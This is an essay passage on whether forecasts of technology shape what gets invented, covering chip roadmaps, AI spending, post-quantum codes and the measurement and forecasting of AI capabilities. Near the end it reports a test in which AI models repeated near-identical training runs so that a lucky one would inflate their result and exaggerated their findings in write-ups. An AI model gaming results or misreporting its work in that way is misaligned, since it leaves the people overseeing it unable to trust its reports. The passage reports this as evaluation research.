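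An example shows why the timing and size of an improvement both matter. Suppose a firm needs a machine for the next ten years. Today's version costs 100 and saves 20 a year, so buying it now brings a net gain of 100, ignoring interest. The firm expects a better version in two years, at the same price, that will save 40 a year. If it waits, it will save 320 over the remaining eight years, for a net gain of 220. Buying now and replacing the machine in two years would bring only 160, so the firm should wait.

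If the new version saved only 22 a year, waiting would bring 76, and the firm should buy today's machine. It should also buy today's machine if the better version will take six years to arrive, since waiting would then bring only 60. A forecast delays adoption only if the expected improvement is large and will arrive soon.

Buyers who wait for a predicted drop in price can make the forecast false if the improvement depends on sales. Under Wright's law, costs fall as production accumulates, so if every buyer waits for the cheaper version, manufacturers make few machines and the cheaper version arrives late. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so waiting would not delay the cheaper version. In practice, some buyers can't wait, and their purchases keep production going.

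### The next innovator

The threat of a successor affects inventors as well as buyers. In *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992) described an economy in which each innovator earns a monopoly profit until somebody makes the next innovation. As in other neo-Schumpeterian models, everyone knows how likely the next innovation is.

Let $\pi$ be the yearly profit, $r$ the interest rate and $\lambda$ the chance per year that a successor replaces the innovation. An investor who owns an innovation worth $V$ gives up $rV$ a year in interest, so its yearly profit, minus the expected loss from replacement, must equal that amount:

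$$rV = \pi - \lambda V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{\pi}{r + \lambda}$$

With a yearly profit of 10, interest of 5% and a replacement rate of 5%, the innovation is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.05) = 100. If people expect faster progress and put the replacement rate at 20%, it is worth only 10/(0.05 + 0.20) = 40. A project that costs 60 is therefore worthwhile at a replacement rate of 5% but not at 20%. This means that expecting rapid progress can discourage the research that progress depends on.

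That need not make the forecast false, for the reason Grunberg and Modigliani gave. Suppose a laboratory costs 0.6 a year to run and has a 1% chance each year of making the next innovation. It covers its costs only if that innovation is worth at least 60. If everyone expected 20 laboratories, and so a replacement rate of 20%, an innovation would be worth 40 and no laboratory would cover its costs. If everyone expected five, an innovation would be worth 100 and many more laboratories would open. If everyone expected about 12, about 12 would operate, producing a new innovation every eight or nine years on average. Like the households with solar panels, each laboratory gains less when there are more of the others, so a forecaster can publish this rate of innovation and still be right.

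Aghion and Howitt also found that growth can stop if firms expect so much research to follow the next innovation that none of them thinks it worth making. Nobody then learns whether that research would have happened. This is the closest economic theory comes to a forecast that prevents what it predicts. But it requires every firm to have the same expectation, and it leaves out researchers who work for other reasons, such as curiosity or a government contract.

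### The semiconductor roadmap

By contrast, Moore's law, in its original sense, is the best-known example of a forecast that seems to have been self-fulfilling. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to roughly every two years. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, shows that the forecast can't have been self-fulfilling at the start. Moore later said of the 1975 version that he didn't think anybody "was planning their business around it".

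The revised law was also partly wrong. Moore expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep density rising quickly until about 1980. The device failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and progress slowed almost at once. Mollick calculates that the doubling time for memory chips was about 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. People later applied the name "Moore's law" to that pace, so some of the law's apparent accuracy comes from revision.

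Later, firms did plan around it. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, explains that they kept to the schedule because they believed their competitors would, not because it maximised their profits. In Palacio-Vera's terms, they were trackers. Their suppliers had a similar problem, because a new generation of chips requires new lenses, chemicals, measuring instruments and much else at the same time. A company whose part is ready two years before the others will have nobody to sell it to.

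A shared timetable solves this problem. In 1987 the US government decided to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers with a budget of 200 million dollars a year. From 1992 SEMATECH aimed to shorten the interval between chip generations from three years to two. It also sponsored a roadmap, in which chip makers and suppliers worked out together which technologies each generation would need and when, and identified the missing ones that could delay the rest. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the roadmap became international in 1998 and continued until 2016.

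There is good evidence that the roadmaps influenced what engineers worked on. Participants at one early workshop concluded that chips with more than two layers of metal wiring would need flatter insulation between the layers. According to *International Technology Roadmaps*, this led SEMATECH to concentrate on chemical-mechanical planarization, a way of polishing the layers flat.

Whether the roadmap made progress faster is harder to establish. The timing fits. The roadmap of 1994 still assumed three years between generations, but the next generation arrived a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year interval. Prices, adjusted for quality, also began to fall faster in these years. These are some of Flamm's figures for the average yearly change:

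| Product | 1991–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | −40% | −62% |
| Memory chips | −8% | −48% |
| Thyristors and rectifiers | −1% | −13% |
| Diodes and other simple components | +4% | −9% |

Flamm estimates that about half of the fall in microprocessor prices came from cheaper manufacturing, and that the change from a three-year schedule to a two-year one explains between a sixth and a third of that half. The faster schedule would then account for about 8% to 17% of the total fall. Flamm thinks this figure is too low, because smaller components also made chips faster.

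Even this estimate measures the effect of the faster schedule, not of the roadmap, and firms might have sped up without the roadmap. Flamm acknowledges that global competition was growing. Prices of diodes and rectifiers, shown in the last two rows of the table, also began to fall faster at the same time, although their makers had little use for the newest generation of manufacturing equipment. This suggests that there were other causes. But the change was much larger for memory chips, which did depend on that equipment. Flamm also had some stake in the answer, because he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies when he was an official.

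Several roadmaps predicted a return to the three-year interval in later years, and some people in the industry wanted one because new factories were so expensive. But as of 2009, firms had mostly kept to two years. If the published schedule alone had set the pace, they would have slowed down. Each firm seems to have cared more about what its rivals would do than about the roadmap's forecast.

The roadmap probably helped the industry speed up, but it didn't create the trend, which was already decades old, and couldn't easily slow it. It also didn't make the results less new, since engineers still had to invent methods that nobody had used before. Some presumably did so sooner because a committee had announced that the industry would need them.

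### Spending on AI

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have to act on forecasts because they must order computers and electricity years before they know what they will be able to sell. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, disclosed in a securities filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (Fortune, November 2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion.

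At that rate, Anthropic would take in 340 billion dollars over five years, well under half of what it has promised to spend. If revenue grew by 10% every quarter, the five-year total would be about 1.07 trillion dollars. Revenue had grown by about 47% over the previous quarter, so assuming 10% isn't extravagant, but the company can't know that growth will last. The commitments make sense only to someone who believes such a forecast.

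Even the figures behind such forecasts can be unclear. In September 2026 many outlets reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of 70 billion dollars. "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported" (Axios, October 2026) explained that this figure counted sales through partners in full. "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (Fortune, December 2026) put the figure at about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. An investor who projected growth from the September figure would have started about 40% too high.

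The expectations behind this spending may be partly self-fulfilling, since investors who expect better AI pay for the computers that developers use to improve it. Like the chip makers, each AI company also has reason to keep spending while it expects its rivals to. But the Aghion–Howitt effect reduces the incentive to spend. If a model earned 10 billion dollars a year and a successor replaced it after six months on average, the replacement rate would be 2 per year and the model would be worth 10/(0.05 + 2), or about 4.9 billion dollars. A company would spend more than that on the model only if the work also helped with the next one, or if dropping out would cost the company even more.

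If Knight is right, the owners of chips, power stations and suitable land will gain when everybody expects demand for AI to grow, because they can charge for that growth in advance. Anthropic had an operating loss of 567 million dollars in the same quarter and blamed it mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss fits Knight's theory, but one quarter's loss is weak evidence, and a young company may lose money for many other reasons.

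Financial markets give mixed evidence of how much investors expect from AI. If people thought AI would soon make nearly everyone much richer, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term American bond rates fell, on average, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. They interpret this as a sign that investors lowered their estimate of either future growth or the chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. Two years of releases is a small sample, and other news also affects bonds. Still, people who pay high prices for shares in AI companies may expect those companies to do well without expecting AI to transform the economy.

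Physical constraints, such as the supply of electricity, can also limit how far people can act on a forecast. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 ("AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds", Enlit World, April 2026). The International Energy Agency projects that they will use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies ("IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030", Asianet Newsable, November 2026). The agency also warns that planned projects in places such as Texas and Denmark far exceed what their grids can now support, and that companies will not build all of them. If power companies believe the projection and build new lines and power stations, they will make it easier for data centres to reach that level, but if they doubt it, the shortage of power may keep demand below the projection.

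A company that signs a contract for computing commits to a certain amount of hardware without settling what the computers will run. Its researchers still have to find the methods that will make the hardware worth having.

### Codes for a computer that might come

Sometimes people act on a forecast to make part of it false. Much of the encryption that protects messages and payments relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large enough quantum computer could. Governments and companies are therefore replacing it with post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems they expect to be hard for quantum computers too.

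Organizations that hold secret data have to prepare early for quantum computers that can break today's encryption, because an attacker can store encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists. If a hospital must keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 7 years to change its systems, it is already late unless the machine is at least 17 years away. The hospital needs only a rough date to plan, not an understanding of how the machine will work. Since being late is much worse than being early, it should prepare for the early end of the range.

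In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of unexpected results that an AI model had found about lattice problems, on which the main post-quantum cryptographic systems depend. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, according to "AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say" (The Record, December 2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than any previously known method.

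The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography" (November 2026) that the attack does not break the American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to continue the move. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets those standards, said in "NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security" (December 2026) that it remained confident in them.

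The episode shows a weakness in acting on a forecast, because the response can depend on a second forecast. The planners had foreseen the danger to the old codes, but their defence depended on nobody finding a fast way to solve the new problems. That was a forecast about future mathematical knowledge, the kind Popper thought nobody could make. It has held so far for the systems in use, but a cautious planner would now want to be able to replace the new codes as well.

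If the move to post-quantum codes succeeds, a large quantum computer may one day arrive and do very little damage. The warnings would still have been correct, because people were warned only that the machine would expose their secrets if they kept the old codes. The quantum computer would be just as new as if nobody had expected it, though far less disruptive. Expecting it has also already led to other inventions, because cryptographers would otherwise have had much less reason to develop post-quantum codes.

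### Accuracy, profit and what people invent

Belief in a forecast can prevent a change, cause it or have no effect on it, depending on how people want to behave relative to one another. When they prefer to do the opposite of others, as with the solar panels or the laboratories, a forecast that ignores this reaction will be wrong, but a forecaster who knows the reaction can usually correct for it. Belief can make a forecast come true when people want to move together, as the chip makers did. Knight's mechanism removes the special profit from a change that still happens, so it need not affect the forecast's accuracy. Expected successors can affect both profit and accuracy, since they lower the value of an innovation and may slow the rate at which new ones appear.

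These mechanisms can therefore reduce the number of new things people make, or delay them. This supports part of Cao and colleagues' argument, though the semiconductor roadmap probably had the opposite effect. But making fewer inventions is different from making ones that are less new. For example, a lamp that arrives two years late because its buyers waited has no more predecessors than it would have had on time.

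A forecast could do more damage by changing which inventions people attempt, especially if it names a method as well as a goal. Suppose a committee had written a roadmap for the blue LED in 1985. If the roadmap had set only the goal of an efficient blue LED by 1995, it might have encouraged every laboratory with a promising material. But most specialists preferred zinc selenide, so a roadmap that also named a material would probably have named that one. Funders who trusted it could have stopped paying for work on gallium nitride, and the gallium nitride LEDs people now use might have come much later.

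## Predicting new AI capabilities and their effects

The imaginary committee of 1985 could have set a sensible goal for the blue LED and still named the wrong material. AI is a good test of whether forecasters now do better. Researchers publish dated predictions about it, and companies release new models every few weeks, so checking the predictions doesn't take decades.

### Hours and index points

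METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their progress in human working time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person $t$ hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

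$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ from model to model. The model's time horizon is the task length at which $P$ is 50%. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the horizon is 8 hours, and the model succeeds on 88% of 2-hour tasks and 12% of 32-hour ones. This doesn't mean that the model works alone for 8 hours, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

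In METR's original data (restated in METR, 2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise every year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

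The research group Epoch AI uses a more abstract scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which merges scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. This lets researchers compare models even after the older tests have become too easy. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

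METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

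Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equally hard to achieve, so progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

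### The invention that changed the slope

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her median. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but her forecast may turn out to be more accurate than she thought in March.

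Forecasts over longer periods have been less accurate. Extending the 7-month doubling time from one hour in March 2025 would have given about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR measured.

Epoch AI found that the best models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year on the index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, so a forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted about 148 for November 2026. The record is now 174. Five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the forecaster would have missed about five doublings.

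Most of the error comes from one innovation. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that a program marks as correct. The rate of improvement then more than doubled. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the cost of hard disks without knowing about new sensors because the sensors only continued an existing trend. But reasoning models changed the trend, so an accurate aggregate forecast of AI capabilities required some knowledge of the innovation itself.

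Extending the new rate worked much better. A line rising 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score of 137 reaches about 167 in November 2026, 7 points below the 174 announced that month for Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who announced the score in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that it was above the earlier trend but cautioned that it was one data point. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) soon reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied it. But nobody could have estimated the new slope in September 2024 from a single model.

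Knowing about the innovation did not make its future easy to predict either. In a review of its work in 2025, Epoch AI warned that capability growth could soon slow, because developers had said they could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace for more than a year or two. The record scores of November 2026 show no slowdown so far.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR's range for the speed-up is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

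The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of improvement doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither has doubled twice. Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. If so, an observer in 2025 could have predicted Anthropic's acceleration from OpenAI's, as the engineers with a secret blue LED could have predicted Nichia's. The data so far fit both explanations, but the rate should keep rising as models get better at research if METR is right, and settle if nostalgebraist is.

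### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Knowing a model's level on an index is not enough to predict what it will be able to do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers could use the size of a model, the amount of data and the computing power to predict its overall performance on its training text (an aggregate forecast), but not its specific abilities (a content forecast).

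The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues called these abilities "emergent", meaning that small models perform no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do much better (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Multi-step reasoning was one example. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness might come from how researchers score the models.

Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each symbol right with probability $q$, independently of the others, its score is

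$$\text{score} = q^{10}$$

As $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A researcher who looks only at the score sees almost nothing and then a leap, even though $q$ has improved steadily.

This was a good objection, but it didn't settle the matter. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that better metrics remove only some of the irregularity. A smooth curve for $q$ also helps only a forecaster who has thought to measure $q$. Someone who needs to know when a model will complete a whole task still has to forecast the leap.

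*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 tasks on which other researchers had tested models of different sizes. Performance improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse with size, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the setup could also change the pattern. On one test of common sense, results rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, partly because the groups formatted the task differently. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

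In November 2026, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduced a better method for predicting how large models would do on tests where small models score close to zero. The method gives the small models part of a worked solution. A small model that fails a problem may solve it after reading half the solution, and the size of the hint it needs shows how far it is from solving the problem alone.

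Let $C$ be the logarithm of the computing power used in training and $H$ the share of the solution revealed. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling, their law is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}$$

so a larger hint can stand in for more computing power. Suppose a small model scores 27% when it sees half the solution and 62% when it sees three-quarters. Another model with ten times the computing power scores 62% with half the solution. A quarter of the solution is then worth a factor of ten in computing power, and half of it a factor of a hundred. A model with a hundred times the small model's computing power should therefore score about 27% with no hint at all.

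Van Adrichem and colleagues used the method to predict a large model's score on a test of school mathematics to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The ordinary method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several tests and families of models, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is a real advance in predicting whether a model that hasn't been trained yet will pass a particular test. It probably also means that some abilities once called unpredictable were only hard to measure in small models. But somebody first has to write the test, and either know the solutions or have a stronger model that can guide the small one. So developers still can't use hints to find abilities that nobody has thought of testing, or to predict when an unsolved problem will be solved.

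### What forecasters missed in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, is easy to make forecasts about because it takes place every year with known rules. Early in 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Given their forecasts, this result carried about 3.6 bits of surprise for Christiano and at most 2.6 for Yudkowsky. In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, according to "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest" (AFP, July 2026).

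Both forecasters had specified the level of performance in advance but thought AI was unlikely to reach it by that date. The method also differed from what many people had expected. The challenge that prompted their discussion required proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, while the 2025 systems wrote theirs in ordinary English.

Mathematicians had no comparable scale for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude on November 20, 2026 ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

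Neither of the main measures of AI progress could have given a date for this proof. METR's measure depends on how long people take to finish a task, and nobody had finished this one. A forecaster might have tried counting the work already spent on it. If the proof required 100 years of one person's work, at 2,000 hours a year, the horizon would have had to grow from 27 hours to 200,000. That takes nearly 13 doublings, or almost four years at 3.6 months each, so the forecaster would have expected the proof around autumn 2030.

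The calculation goes wrong mainly because a time horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time, whereas a famous problem needs only one success. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance and the attempts are independent, a thousand of them will succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(0.999)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Lean makes this practical because a computer can reject the failed attempts without anyone having to read them. The figure is only an illustration, since real attempts share the same mistakes and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. But it shows how a model that usually fails can still produce a great result.

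This also suggests a way to predict what kind of ability will appear, as well as its level. In a study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Developers can use these checks for reinforcement learning, and users can use them to find a good answer among many bad ones. A forecaster who understood this in 2025 could have expected striking results in formal mathematics and computer security before fields such as history or management.

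That would have been a modest content forecast that identified the field correctly but didn't describe the proof. No such forecast could have included the proof's mathematical ideas because, by Popper's argument, predicting them would have meant already having them. The rule about checkable answers also explains 2026 with the benefit of hindsight. It would be more convincing if forecasters used it to name the fields that will advance next, and the ones that will lag, before the results are in.

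### From benchmarks to ordinary work

People usually forecast effects by starting with a capability and asking what users will do with it, but the capability itself may be different in the workplace. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

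Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the gap between horizons at work and METR's is widening. If both doubled at the same rate, a factor of 33, or about five doublings, would put horizons at work a year and a half behind METR's, which would hardly matter to a long-term forecast. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that models do worse on messy ones, so Naam's criticism applies less to METR's measurements than to people who read them as a forecast of work.

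His comparison also makes it hard to say whether *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, was too fast or too slow. The scenario implied horizons more than 100 times as long as those Naam found at the two companies. Yet Mowshowitz judges that the speed-up METR found in Anthropic's research puts events several months ahead of the scenario. Both may be right, because developers can get large gains from AI that does many short, checkable pieces of research, even when it can't take over a long project.

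Epoch AI has tried to measure ordinary work directly. In February, one of its researchers tested AI on his own job. It failed every task, and he forecast that it would no longer do so by the end of the decade. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results on a larger set of the group's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models earned 65% of the marks. This suggests the February forecast may have been too cautious, although the tasks were different and a person may still need to redo a report that earns 65% of the marks.

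### More flaws, and the same share of attacks

Security researchers could easily have predicted that people would use models that read and write code well to find flaws in software. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (Clubic, November 2026).

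Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady, the number they exploit can rise. If they exploit 1.4% of 100,000 flaws, that is about 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. But the flaws existed before anyone found them, and each one that a company repairs is one fewer for attackers to discover later. In an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, published in October, Stewart (2026) announced data indicating that the number of cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. So the direct effect was foreseeable, but the effect on victims depends on whether defenders install repairs faster than attackers write attacks.

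AI may be about to change that race too. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which a freely available model read published Firefox fixes and worked out how to attack users who hadn't installed them yet. It succeeded against six versions, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI's researchers expect such attacks to become more common. This forecast has a clear test, but we don't yet know whether it is right.

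AI can change people's plans before it changes their jobs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for "Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math" (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

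Worried people may have been more likely to respond, and nobody knows yet how many will leave. Their answers are forecasts, which could be self-fulfilling if the respondents stop applying for posts. They could also be wrong. Making proofs easier to produce might reduce the demand for people who prove things, or it might increase the demand for people who can choose problems and explain the results. A forecaster who had known the exact date of the Riemann proof would still have had to guess which of these skills universities would prefer.

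### Norman's law

Don Norman, an American design researcher, doubts that anyone can predict a technology's effects well. In 1963 Dennis Gabor, who later won a Nobel Prize for inventing holography, wrote that people cannot predict the future but can invent futures. Norman replies in *You can't predict the future by inventing it* that this is false, because successful inventions change the world in ways that nobody can foresee when they appear. His law of prediction is that inventions can change the future, but "their long-term impact cannot be predicted".

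Norman's law is too strong if taken literally. In 1985 a forecaster could have predicted that efficient lamps would save electricity and close filament bulb factories, and decades later both had happened. These effects follow almost directly from what the lamp does. The law is more plausible for effects that depend on a long series of choices by other people, because each choice adds uncertainty. A forecaster with an 80% chance of being right about each of five successive choices has only a 33% chance of being right about all five.

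The AI data can't properly test the law because they cover months and Norman was writing about decades. The data still fit the distinction between direct and indirect effects. People could predict that AI would find software flaws, but they had little reason to expect that the share of flaws exploited would stay near 1.4% while the number of known flaws doubled.

A fair test would be to ask many forecasters today for the probability of specific effects in 2, 5, 10 and 20 years, such as a change in the number of people employed in mathematics departments. A simple baseline would be that present trends continue. If the forecasters beat the baseline at 2 years but not at 20, Norman would be right about the long term. His law also implies that inventors should do no better than anyone else, so the forecasters should include people who build AI, whose answers can be compared with those of economists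 and historians.

### When the forecaster can invent

AI systems now make forecasts too. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, which no AI had won before ("Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future", AFP, October 2026). In a separate comparison by Metaculus on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie. The gap in spring 2025 had been 20 points, according to "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026). But the contest's organisers write the questions, so the systems only judge outcomes that somebody else has already described.

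Language models can also predict research results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models and human experts two versions of a paper's summary, one with altered findings. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) built a system to predict which of two research ideas would do better in tests. It was right 77% of the time.

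This kind of prediction could increase the number of inventions. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, 50 of them good, and a model that selects 77% of the good ones and 23% of the bad. The model would select about 257 ideas, of which about 38 are good. If the laboratory tested only those, about 15% of its experiments would succeed, compared with 5% without the model. Cao and colleagues expect prediction to use up novelty, but in this example it produces more novelty from the same budget. However, a model trained on past successes might reject an idea as promising as gallium nitride along with the bad ones.

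Coming up with the idea is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI gave two models a problem that human researchers had recently solved, without letting them see the solution. Each model had 3,000 hours on a specialised processor to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. The human researchers' solution, self-distillation policy optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

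GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by adapting older techniques, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make the result look better. They also exaggerated their findings in their write-ups, and people had to check everything.

Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training. These models did better but still didn't match the paper. Knowing the idea was evidently not enough, much as knowing that gallium nitride might work didn't help most laboratories grow the crystal. The test covers a single method, and its results could change quickly. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar result from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton where AI agents wrote papers that human researchers rejected. The CRUX researchers recorded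 their predictions before the agents started work, which other evaluators would do well to copy.

If models do become good inventors, forecasting the rate of progress will get harder, because the thing that people are forecasting will also help to determine the rate. Let $E$ be the number of index points gained from today, and suppose that the speed of research doubles with every $k$ points:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = 14 \times 2^{E/k}$$

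The table gives the solution for three strengths of this feedback.

| Feedback | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 points | 28 points |
| Speed doubles every 40 points | 16 points | 38 points |
| Speed doubles every 20 points | 19 points | 102 points |

After a year the three cases are only a few points apart, and Epoch AI's estimates for single models are uncertain by about 3 points either way. After two years the cases are very far apart. Shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data would presumably stop progress in the fastest case long before it reached 102 points. But the forecaster has to estimate those limits, and can't learn them from a year of smooth data.

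The developers know more about the feedback than anyone else. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers move faster. Outsiders must therefore predict progress from public scores, while a few insiders can see which methods are working. A company that can invent with its own models also chooses when to try and what to release, so any forecast about the company is partly a forecast of those decisions.

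### Telling kind from level

To find out whether anyone can predict which new capabilities AI will gain, researchers would need to compare detailed forecasts with forecasts based only on the overall level of capability. An independent group could write 100 tasks from many fields that no current model can do, and keep the exact tests secret so that developers couldn't train for them. One forecaster would use only the trend in the index to predict how many tasks the best model will pass in a year. Another would give a separate probability for each task.

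Suppose the models pass 30 of 100 tasks. A forecaster who predicted that total but couldn't tell which tasks the models were more likely to pass would give each a 30% chance, and the average surprise would be 0.88 bits per task. Suppose a second forecaster gave 30 tasks an 80% chance and the other 70 about a 9% chance. If the models passed 24 of the 30 and 6 of the 70, the average surprise would be 0.51 bits. The difference of 0.37 bits measures how much the second forecaster knew about the kind of progress, beyond its amount.

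The group should also test simple rules, such as sorting the tasks by how easily a computer can check the answer. If that rule saved nearly as many bits as the expert's judgement, forecasters could use it with little effort. The group could also test hinted scaling laws on the tasks with known solutions.

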